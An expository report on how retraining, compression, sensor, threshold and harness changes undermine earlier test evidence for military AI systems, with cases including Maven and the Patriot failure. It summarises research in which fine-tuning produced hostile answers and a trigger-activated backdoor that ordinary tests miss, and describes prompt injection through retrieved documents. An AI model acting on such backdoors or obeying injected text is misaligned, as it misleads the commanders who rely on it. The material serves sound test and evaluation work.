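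A bug fix can cause trouble when operators have learned to work around the bug. If the gun's display overstates range by a tenth, crews who want to fire at 1,000 metres may learn to wait until it reads 1,100. If a contractor then corrects the display, crews who keep their old habit will fire 100 metres too early, so they become less effective even though the display is more accurate. The classifier is still in its tested configuration if it never used the displayed range. But the gun and crew are no longer the combination that was tested, and retraining the crew creates a new combination rather than restoring the old one.

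The people who write such a fix may not know about the habit. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset their mission systems in flight. The aircraft's maintenance system cannot log these resets automatically, and DOT&E reports that pilots have historically under-reported them. This is evidence that workarounds can go unrecorded, though it doesn't show that a fix has ever caught a pilot unprepared.

Finally, suppose a headquarters summarises intelligence reports with a language model that runs on a vendor's servers, and the vendor replaces the model for all its customers. The headquarters did not ask for the update and may not hear of it. The update is still an adjustment, because the vendor maintains the system and changed it deliberately. It has an author and a date, but perhaps only the vendor knows them, so the headquarters could easily mistake the update for drift. For any claim about the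 summaries, the tested configuration is no longer the one in use. With the gun, a technician might find an old camera in a storeroom or reload the earlier model, but the headquarters can go back only if the vendor still offers the old version. Even an unchanged version name is weak evidence that the system is the same, since the vendor may have altered the filters or standing instructions around the model.

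## Changes to the model itself

Developers can change a fielded model in four main ways. They can retrain it on new data, as the contractor did with the hypothetical gun, or fine-tune it on a small set of examples for a particular task. They can compress or convert it to run on a smaller chip, or replace it with a different model. All four change the calculation that turns an input into an output. Any of them can cause failures on cases that the old model handled correctly, even if the average score stays the same or improves.

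### Retraining and negative flips

To retrain the gun's model, the contractor adds labelled pictures of the new drones to the old training set. A training program runs the pictures through the model in batches, measures how far the model's scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of these adjustments, the contractor saves the parameters and ships them to the base.

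The old helicopter pictures are still in the training set, so they influence the result. But training reduces the total error over all the pictures, and a few new mistakes on helicopters add little to that total if mistakes on drones fall sharply. The result also depends on chance, because developers commonly shuffle the pictures and start training from random values. The Department of Defense manual on testing AI-enabled systems warns that several training runs on the same inputs may produce different models.

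A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the problem, defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test inputs that are negative flips. The new model's accuracy is therefore the old model's accuracy, plus the positive flip rate, minus the negative flip rate. Accuracy rises whenever positive flips outnumber negative ones, regardless of which inputs flipped.

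The table gives invented results for the gun. An analyst has run the old and new models on the same 1,000 recorded pictures.

| Picture shows | Pictures | Old model right | New model right | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar drones | 500 | 480 | 485 | 5 | 10 |
| New drones | 200 | 150 | 190 | 2 | 42 |
| Birds | 250 | 240 | 236 | 7 | 3 |
| Friendly helicopters | 50 | 50 | 44 | 6 | 0 |
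| All | 1,000 | 920 | 955 | 20 | 55 |

Accuracy has risen from 92 to 95.5 percent, mainly because the new model recognises the new drones, and the negative flip rate is only 2 percent. But the old model recognised all 50 helicopters, and the new one gets 6 of them wrong. The contractor could truthfully report that the new model is better without telling the base about the helicopter errors. From the two accuracy figures alone, an analyst could tell only that there were between 0 and 45 negative flips, because the new model makes 45 mistakes in total and any number of them might be new.

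Some negative flips do more harm than others. If the new model mistakes a helicopter for a bird, the gun system does not recommend firing, but if it mistakes the helicopter for a hostile drone, the system may. Choosing the model with the higher average is reasonable when all mistakes do about the same harm, as in sorting holiday photographs. But the claim about friendly aircraft concerns a single class, and better results on drones cannot make up for worse results on that class. The claim also rested on individual passes by particular aircraft, and a higher average does not show whether the new model would handle those passes correctly.

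Negative flips are common enough that researchers have spent several years trying to reduce them. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) examines much the same procedure as the gun's contractor used, in which developers train on the old and new data together. This procedure improves accuracy but produces a high negative flip rate, which the paper proposes to reduce by blending the parameters of the old and new models. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) examines negative flips in active learning, in which developers repeatedly choose which new examples would be most useful to label. A force that sends puzzling pictures back from the field for labelling would be doing something similar, and would face the problem in every round of labelling and retraining.

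The risk is greatest when developers add a class, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). If the contractor had given the new drones their own class instead of filing them under "hostile drone", every picture would have had one more score competing with the correct one. The paper explains the risk in terms of the margin, which is roughly how far the correct score is ahead of its nearest rival. When margins are small, a slight shift can flip a correct answer to a wrong one. In extreme cases, the paper notes, flips also affect pictures that the old model had classified with high confidence. Retesting only the pictures on which the old model was unsure would therefore save time but could miss some of the worst changes.

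### Fine-tuning on a narrow task

Fine-tuning starts from the parameters of a finished model and continues training on a small, specialised set of examples. An army might fine-tune a general language model on a few thousand old supply reports so that it drafts new ones in the right format. Fine-tuning corrects the parameters the same way retraining does, but its training set usually doesn't cover most of what the model could already do. The old helicopter pictures constrained the result in the gun's case, but nothing in the supply reports penalises the model for changing its answers about medicine or the law of war, which come from the same parameters.

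Betley, Tan and colleagues describe an extreme case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers used similar code but had the user ask for insecure examples for a class. The code was evidently not the whole cause, and a tester who read only the code would have had trouble predicting which training set would cause the harmful behavior.

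The researchers also made a version that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

The researchers in these experiments deliberately chose bad training data, and the effect was weaker in some other models, so fine-tuning on old supply reports would probably not make a model hostile. But the experiments show that a test team cannot assume a change confined to one task leaves results on other tasks intact. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards even when the training examples are harmless.

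### Compression and conversion

Suppose the base moves the gun onto a truck, where the computer has less power and cooling, and an integrator shrinks the model to fit. Quantisation does this by storing each parameter less precisely, for example in 8 bits (256 possible values) instead of 32 bits. Pruning removes the parameters that seem to contribute least. Conversion translates the model into a format that a different chip can run, and the new chip may round numbers or order its sums differently.

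This work can change the model's answers, even though the integrator adds no data and does not intend to change any answer. Each rounding error passes through many layers of sums before it reaches the scores. The error makes no difference if "friendly aircraft" is far ahead of "hostile drone", but it can reverse their order if the two scores are nearly equal.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) examined which of an image classifier's answers change when it is compressed. They trained many classifiers at each level of compression to separate its effect from chance differences between training runs. Average accuracy held up surprisingly well. The damage was concentrated in a narrow subset of pictures, disproportionately of kinds that were rare in the training data. Many of the affected pictures were unusual or noisy ones that people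 also found hard to classify.

A plausible explanation is that the parameters a network needs for rare cases add little to its average score, so they look expendable. Friendly helicopters make up 50 of the 1,000 pictures in the table. If compression only made the network misclassify 5 of them that it had previously got right, average accuracy would drop by half a percentage point. An engineer might well call that a success, even though the gun's accuracy on friendly helicopters would have dropped by ten percentage points.

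In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues compared compressed language models with the originals on standard tests. Even when the two had similar accuracy, some answers had changed from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right, so the changes cancelled out in the average.

The Department of Defense manual explicitly requires that evaluations of a model inside a complete system consider the potential effects of compression or conversion when the model runs on different platforms. The requirement is sensible, but testers could formally meet it by reporting an average across classes. They would need results for each class to detect the losses that Hooker and colleagues found.

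### Replacing one model with another

A replacement shares no parameters with the old model, and often has a different internal design and different training data. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) considers the mildest case, in which developers train a new design on the same data. The new model may misclassify fewer pictures overall and still misclassify some that the old one got right. It may also lose robustness, so that an adversary can fool it by slightly altering a picture it would otherwise classify correctly, even though the same alteration would have failed on the old model. A test that used only unaltered pictures would not detect this loss, which is a serious gap when a weapon's targets belong to an enemy who wants to fool it.

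Vendors sometimes replace a language model under the same product name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The March version correctly identified whether numbers were prime 84 percent of the time, and the June version 51 percent. Over the same period, the older GPT-3.5 improved at the task. GPT-4 declined partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. Whatever the cause, users who had written their instructions for the March version got worse answers. These versions are long obsolete, but the results show that a vendor's routine updates can improve one model and worsen another on the same task.

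### Crews who know the old model's mistakes

Operators also get used to a model's mistakes, so an update can cause them to make errors, much as the corrected range display did.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) recruited online workers for a game modelled on an inspection line. In each round, a worker received a recommendation from an AI system and decided whether an object was defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or work out the answer independently, which took longer. The system's mistakes followed a pattern tied to visible features of the objects, so workers could learn when to distrust it. Partway through, the researchers switched to a system that was more accurate overall. When the new system made mistakes on objects that the old one had judged correctly, the worker and system together could do worse than before.

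The researchers then checked whether ordinary updates have this property, using real data on reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths. Standard training methods did not reliably preserve the old model's correct answers. Penalising new errors during training helped, but it reduced accuracy somewhat.

The effect can be worked out for the gun from the earlier table. The old model makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 pictures. Suppose its crews have learned to catch 80 percent of them, so that 16 get through. The new model makes 45 mistakes, of which 25 are old ones that it shares with its predecessor and 20 are negative flips. The crews still catch 20 of the 25 familiar mistakes. If they catch none of the unfamiliar ones, 25 mistakes get through, compared with 16 before the update. The crews would have to catch at least 10 of the 20 new mistakes for the better model to produce a better team. (As with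 the earlier catch rates, this ignores correct recommendations that a crew overrules.)

A trial with operators before an update is therefore evidence about crews working with a model whose faults they knew, or at least had been trained on. Test reports often treat the catch rate as a property of the crew alone, as if an analyst could combine last year's catch rate with the new model's error rate. In the invented example, multiplying 45 mistakes by last year's miss rate of 20 percent gives 9 uncaught mistakes, when the real number might be 25. Experience with the old model may even become a handicap, since a new operator has no habits to unlearn and might check helicopters more carefully than a veteran.

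Crews could learn the new pattern. In the game, workers found out after each decision whether they had been right, which is rarely possible at an air base. A crew that declines to fire on a distant object may never discover what it was. Poor feedback would also have made the old habits harder to form. But friendly helicopters pass so seldom, and mistakes about them are so rare, that a crew could serve an entire tour without seeing enough to adjust.

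### How far civilian results carry over

Apart from the manual, all the work described so far is civilian research, most of it using public data. The mechanism should also apply to military classifiers, because it depends on how training works rather than on what the images show. A developer who retrains a military image classifier by the usual methods should therefore expect some negative flips until a comparison shows otherwise. The flip rate, however, depends on the model, the data and the size of the change, so a rate measured on everyday photographs would be nearly useless as an estimate for infrared images of drones.

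Military systems are probably worse placed in some respects. Armed forces have few pictures of the rare events that concern them most, and the compression results suggest that accuracy falls first on rare cases. But a military developer may update a narrow classifier far less often than a technology company updates a consumer product, and may keep a fixed set of pictures for comparing the old and new versions. The independent test sets that US testers hold back from developers would work well for this.

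The findings about people are harder to transfer to military crews. Unlike online workers playing a simple game, trained crews have procedures and supervisors, and may be less inclined to rely on hunches about when the machine is wrong. Their training could also make the problem worse if an instructor teaches a known fault of the old model as a rule. An experiment with military crews before and after a real update would be more informative than further argument about online workers.

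### The Maven Smart System

The US military replaced a model on a large scale in 2026. The Maven Smart System, a platform built by the American data company Palantir, analyses battlefield data and identifies targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. More recently, users have also run commercial language models inside the platform. People familiar with it told the BBC that data from Maven went into Anthropic's Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

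The change resulted from a contract dispute, not poor performance. Anthropic refused to drop terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the models for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing out the company's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the replacement took place in a system that was supporting combat operations.

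It also involved more than swapping one model for another. *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, a March Reuters report carried by CNA, cited two people familiar with the matter who said that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's tools. One expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of its software. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such systems "are not just plug and play". If the new arrangement performs differently, the cause could be the model, the rebuilt software or the way they work together.

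Even the date when Maven stopped using Claude is uncertain. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude, which they described as embedded in Maven, a week before officials announced in October that they had stopped. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* confirms the announcement. Michael's statement and the BBC's account could both be true if some users kept access to Claude after the main workflows had moved.

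It is also unclear which model did what before the change, which makes a tested baseline harder to establish. Michael said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". But *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited a government version of xAI's Grok with improving the efficiency of Maven's workflows during the Iran campaign. He did so in a sworn statement for a court case about xAI's data centre.

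Little information about re-evaluation is public. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. In September, Michael told reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television in October that the replacement had not affected operations.

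Users' preferences and speed are useful to know, but they don't measure error. Analysts can prefer a model that writes more clearly even if it makes different mistakes. Sankar, whose company carried out the work, may have meant only that the service was not interrupted. Neither man described comparing the old and new models on the same cases, or running a new trial with analysts who had spent months learning where Claude went wrong.

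The most recent public test figures predate the replacement. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, cites evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in which Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time in 2024, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures measure object recognition, so they would be a poor baseline for a language model that sorts reports and drafts briefs. The commentary also argues that the Department of Defense relies on vendors' benchmarks and lacks the staff to evaluate such models independently, while its strategy calls for adopting new ones within 30 days of release. The department's manual does not yet cover language models because it excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature.

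The Pentagon may have compared the new models thoroughly with the old one in classified work, and it would have had good reasons to keep the results secret. The new models may also be better. Outsiders have no evidence either way, and some of that evidence may now be difficult to produce. To count negative flips, testers need the old model's answers as well as the new one's. With Claude removed, they can use any answers they saved, but they cannot test it on new cases.

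Sankar added that users who build AI applications on the platform choose which model to use. Two analysts may therefore be working with different models, and testers of "Maven" would have to specify which model they tested.

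## Changes to sensors, settings, data and surrounding software

Maintainers and integrators can change how a system behaves without changing its model or the model's version number. On the hypothetical gun, the camera determines which numbers reach the classifier, and the alarm threshold determines which of the classifier's scores trigger an alarm. Two headquarters using the same language model can get different answers because the software around it supplies different instructions and documents.

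### From the lens to the classifier

A classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. The camera affects these numbers. Its lens determines how much sky the picture covers and how much detail a distant drone shows. Sensor chips differ in noise and in sensitivity to each colour. A program inside the camera then balances the colours, lightens shadows, smooths out noise, sharpens edges and compresses the result. The manufacturer can change that program in a firmware update, so the pictures may change even if nobody has fitted a new part.

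*RAWild* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in unprocessed camera data, reduces many of these differences to colour balance, exposure, and how finely the sensor records brightness. Detection accuracy dropped sharply when any of these differed from the training pictures.

Contrast alone can have a large effect on accuracy. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) describes an image classifier running on a circuit board whose camera produces pictures with only a narrow range of greys, unlike the pictures used to train the network. When the researchers reduced dashcam pictures to the same contrast, the classifier was right 47.7 percent of the time in one test and 67.0 percent in another. Stretching the contrast before the pictures reached the network raised both figures to about 78 percent, but slightly reduced accuracy on pictures that already used the full range of greys.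 If an integrator added this step to the gun to suit a low-contrast camera, and a technician later fitted a better one, the step would therefore make the classifier slightly less accurate.

Other sensor changes reduce accuracy much less. In *UniISP* (2026), researchers trained image-processing software only on pictures from a Sony camera and then used it on low-light pictures from a Nikon. The detector scored 32.1 on a 100-point accuracy scale, 2.1 points below a baseline trained on Nikon pictures.

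Average accuracy can still hide changes in individual results, as it does when developers retrain a model. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, ran the same model on several types of phone with nearly identical inputs. Between 14 and 17 percent of the images got a different classification on at least one type. Image processing and compression formats accounted for much of the disagreement, and accuracy figures were a poor measure of it. These percentages would not apply to a military camera. Fine-tuning the model to cope with such variation removed 75 percent of the disagreement, but doing so on a fielded weapon would change the model as well.

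### Position and alignment

Moving a camera also changes the pictures it produces. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect in a driving simulator. The researchers recorded the same traffic with two sets of six cameras, one placed as on a sport utility vehicle and the other as on a small car. The small car's cameras had identical lenses but were closer together and 50 centimetres lower. Models trained on one set were significantly less accurate at locating objects in three dimensions when tested on the other.

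The loss depended on the model's design. The most robust models work with a map of the scene from above, and use each camera's known position to find where each point on the map appears in the pictures. An integrator can give such a model the new camera positions, but a simple picture classifier like the gun's doesn't take camera positions as input. If the base moves the gun from a tower to a truck, its camera will view more drones from below, and how well the classifier handles them will depend on the pictures it was trained on.

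Alignment errors can give the classifier the wrong picture altogether. The gun's software uses the radar track to decide which part of the camera image to crop. If a technician mounts the camera two degrees off, the crop for a drone one kilometre away is centred about 35 metres to one side, and the classifier may receive a picture of empty sky. A low score for "hostile drone" would then be correct, and a test of the classifier alone would not reveal the misalignment.

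Recalibration can correct this error completely. A technician can point the camera at a marker in a known position, measure the offset and enter a correction. But recalibration does not make a new camera's colours and noise match the old one's.

A sensor change can also make an old setting unsuitable. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) used the same model to find people in clean photographs and in photographs degraded in 17 ways, including blur, noise and pixelation. For each condition, they looked for the threshold that best balanced missed people against false detections. This threshold was about 0.27 for clean photographs and about 0.05 for pixelated ones.

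However, choosing the right threshold recovered little of the lost performance, because a threshold cannot restore detail missing from the picture. The average balance across all conditions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.64 with the clean-picture threshold and 0.66 with the best threshold for each condition.

The field engineer who lowered the gun's threshold because it was missing drones may have been unknowingly compensating for the new camera. If misalignment was the cause, lowering the threshold would have added false alarms and done little to reduce the number of missed drones.

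### What a lower threshold does to a crew's alarms

Suppose the gun tracks 1,000 objects a day, of which 10 are hostile drones and 990 are birds or clutter (unwanted radar reflections, such as from rain). At the tested threshold, it raises an alarm for 90 percent of the drones and 1 percent of everything else. A maintainer then lowers the threshold, which raises these rates to 98 and 5 percent.

| | Tested threshold | Lower threshold |
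|---|---|---|
| True alarms a day | 9 | 9.8 |
| False alarms a day | 9.9 | 49.5 |
| All alarms a day | 18.9 | 59.3 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 48% | 17% |
| Drones missed a day | 1 | 0.2 |

The gun now misses one drone every five days instead of one a day, with about 50 more false alarms for each extra drone detected. A commander might well accept that, but five out of six alarms are now false, compared with about half before.

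Testers could easily have missed the importance of a 5 percent false alarm rate because it sounds low. Suppose they had flown 100 drones and 100 harmless objects past the gun on the range. The old threshold would have produced 90 true alarms and 1 false one, and the lower threshold 98 true and 5 false. The share of alarms that were true would have fallen only from 99 to 95 percent. It falls much further at the base because harmless objects there outnumber drones by 99 to 1. An analyst who wants to know what a crew will face therefore needs the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the mix of objects in the sky.

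The change weakens the evidence about the operators even if testers tested both thresholds on the gun itself. Crews got an alarm about every 76 minutes at the old threshold and now get one about every 24 minutes. If crews in the operational test rejected 90 percent of false alarms, about one a day got through. At the same rejection rate, about five a day would now get through, and crews would have to reject 98 percent to keep the number at one.

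Crews may also start to reject true alarms after repeated false alarms from birds. If they approved every true alarm before the change but now dismiss more than about 8 percent, the gun and crew together will stop fewer drones than before. Frequent practice may also make crews better at telling drones from birds. The original trial does not show which effect to expect, because its crews never worked with such a mix of alarms.

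Richard and colleagues argue that operators' reliance on a system can be calibrated only against a defined performance baseline, and a new threshold changes that baseline. Testers have no settled way to predict the consequences without further testing. The Department of Defense concedes in its guidebook on autonomous systems that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

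Some settings affect performance before the model produces a score. Suppose the radar software discards objects slower than 5 metres per second, and a maintainer raises the limit to 12 to filter out birds. The crew gets fewer false alarms, and the classifier remains as accurate on the pictures it receives, but it never receives pictures of drones that hover or approach slowly. A report on the classifier's accuracy would leave out those missed drones, so testers have to count misses starting at the radar.

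### Reference data and live feeds

Data from other systems can change the gun's recommendations too. Suppose an integrator connects the gun to the base's flight schedule and programs it to withhold a recommendation when an object's track matches a scheduled friendly flight. This gives helicopters an extra safeguard, but it also gives some protection to a hostile drone that follows a helicopter's route. If a clerk enters a flight an hour late, the helicopter loses the safeguard, even though the classifier scores it as before.

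Any claim that relies on the feed therefore depends on the feed's quality. The 300 trials took place without the schedule, so they are still evidence about the gun when the feed is down, if nothing else has changed. They do not show how often the schedule is wrong, or whether crews become less careful about helicopters because they trust it.

Feeds can also be correct but late. If a track from the neighbouring unit's radar arrives half a second after the measurement, a drone flying at 20 metres per second has already moved 10 metres. An integrator can correct for the delay by projecting each track half a second forward. If the neighbouring unit later installs a faster link, the track arrives almost at once and the old correction puts the crop 10 metres ahead of the drone, even though each unit has improved its own equipment.

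### The software around a language model

A language model works only from its parameters and current input. A program called a harness assembles this input, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. Integrators can change four things in the harness without changing the model.

The prompt is the text that tells the model what to do. At the hypothetical headquarters that summarises intelligence reports, an integrator might add an instruction to include only confirmed sightings. The summaries would become shorter and perhaps more reliable, but they would omit an early warning from a single source.

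Tools are programs the model can request, such as a database search. If a new search tool returns the ten latest reports instead of the ten most relevant, the model will summarise different material. Memory is text from earlier work that the harness puts back into the input. Keeping a week of summaries may help the model follow a developing story, but it may also lead the model to repeat an error from an earlier summary.

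Data feeds supply new documents. Richard and colleagues explain that an agent's inputs are partly unknown until it runs, because it selects and retrieves some of them itself. A language model may treat text in a retrieved document as an instruction. An enemy who can get a sentence into a new feed may therefore be able to redirect the system, and checking each document's format will not prevent this. Testers who evaluated the headquarters system before an integrator connected the feed could not have tried attacks through it.

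The problem is becoming more important for armed forces. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. Its performance will depend heavily on which systems the agents can reach and what the surrounding software does with the results.

### One model, two harnesses

Most public measurements of how much a harness affects results come from civilian benchmarks. A particularly large difference between harnesses appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes for later turns. The Provider Adapter harness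 also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. The foundation also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
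|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the score at maximum effort was more than three times the score at low effort, but with the Provider Adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference. A test team that had used only the Provider Adapter might reasonably have concluded that maintainers could lower the effort without harm, when doing so with the Standard harness would have greatly reduced the score. Testing settings one at a time is therefore not enough when one setting's effect depends on another.

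OpenAI had described the likely mechanism two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public version of the games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of dropping them, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

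OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra are consistent with its claim. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings makes comparisons between models fair. Both positions are reasonable. A buyer choosing between models may want a common harness, but a unit about to use one needs results from the harness it will run.

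People can easily quote a score without the configuration that produced it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent, so Astra was still far ahead, but part of the apparent gap came from the harness. A military buyer could make the same mistake with a figure from a vendor's brochure.

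The effect is probably unusually large in puzzle games, because a player must remember what it has learned over many moves. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. A model that summarises one report at a time would probably gain much less from better memory. The 37-point difference shows that memory settings can matter a great deal in long tasks, the kind that military agents are supposed to take on, but it is not an estimate for any military system.

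### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence missile battery protecting the nearby air base did not engage the Scud. Patriot was automated but contained no AI, so engineers could trace the fault through its code. Even so, the failure resulted only from the combination of old software, new adjustments and unexpected use.

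GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that engineers had designed the Patriot for Europe, to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries mostly stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound. The Patriot Project Office began adapting the software to these conditions in August 1990 and modified it six times during the conflict. Saǧlam's *Deadly Round-Off Error* (2016), a student paper that draws on congressional hearings, reports that the Army and the manufacturer assessed and incorporated one change for Scuds in less than a week.

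Patriot's radar first searched a wide area. When it detected something that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar system then processed signals only from the range gate, a small area around that point. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud. A wrong prediction could make the system lose a real missile.

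The error came from the way the computer converted clock time. It counted time since start-up in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut off the digits that did not fit. Every converted time was therefore too low by about one part in a million, which amounted to 0.34 seconds after 100 hours.

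GAO attributed the failure to this loss of precision and the long running time. But Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the computer converts both times the same way, their errors almost cancel. Suppose one pulse arrives after exactly 360,000 seconds and another one second later. The old conversion gives 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567, so the difference is still one second to within a millionth of a second.

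According to Skeel, one of the changes made for ballistic missiles introduced a more accurate time conversion. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then take a time produced by the new conversion and subtract one produced by the old. For example, it would subtract 359,999.6567 from 360,001 and get 1.3433 seconds instead of 1. A Scud would travel more than half a kilometre in the extra third of a second, so the computer looked for it too far along its path.

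GAO's figures show how the error grew:

| Hours since start-up | Clock error in seconds | Approximate shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials said that Patriot would lose a Scud at a shift of 50 percent. The error grew in proportion to time, so they could have used the data to calculate that this would happen after about 20 hours, but they did not. They assumed that other users were not running their systems continuously for eight hours or more.

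They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February, they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. Switching a battery off and on would have reset the clock and taken 60 to 90 seconds. Saǧlam reports that the software left the United States on cassettes on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, without the highest delivery priority. By 25 February, the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and the corrected software arrived there the next day.

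The adjustment and the unplanned use both contributed to the failure. If Skeel is right, the incomplete change made a previously harmless rounding error grow with running time. With either the old conversion or the new one used throughout, 100 hours of operation would not have moved the gate noticeably. The long running time then made the error large enough to matter, and the Scud's speed increased the distance that a given clock error produced. If the crew had restarted the battery every few hours, the faulty software would probably still have tracked the missile.

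It is unclear whether anyone had formally ruled out such long use. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, points out that GAO mentions no stated limit on running time in Patriot's requirements. The late patch and the vague warning left a crew using a system that others already knew was inaccurate, though neither caused the fault.

The evidence for the incomplete change is weaker than for the rest. GAO does not mention it, and Skeel attributes it only to "further inquiries". His arithmetic is persuasive, though, because the rounding error alone should have cancelled out. Even correct tracking might not have saved the barracks. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds.

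Repeating short tests after each software change would probably have missed the fault, since the gate moved by only 7 metres in the first hour. Israeli units had collected the data that revealed the fault by attaching recorders to Patriots in service. US commanders also had portable recorders available but chose not to use them, fearing they might cause an unexpected shutdown. After the failure, testers ran Patriot for an extended period to check that long running times caused no other problems.

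## Calculating how much of the old evidence survives

After some adjustments, analysts can calculate how much of a test record still applies. In the hypothetical gun's 300 trials, a failure is a recommendation to fire on a friendly aircraft, and the failure rate is the share of friendly passes that produce one.

### What 300 clean trials show

If the tested gun's true failure rate were 1 percent, each pass would have a 0.99 chance of being clean, and the chance of 300 clean passes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 0.049 (one in twenty). A gun with a higher failure rate would complete the trials without a failure even less often. Statisticians therefore call 1 percent the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

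The bound after *n* trials without a failure is the failure rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the exact solution, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), for small medical studies in which no patient suffers a given side effect. For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 trials, the exact formula gives 0.99 percent and the approximation gives 1 percent.

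The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A perfect gun would always produce 300 clean passes, but a gun that fails on one pass in 200 would also produce them 22 percent of the time. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, testers would need about 3,000 clean passes.

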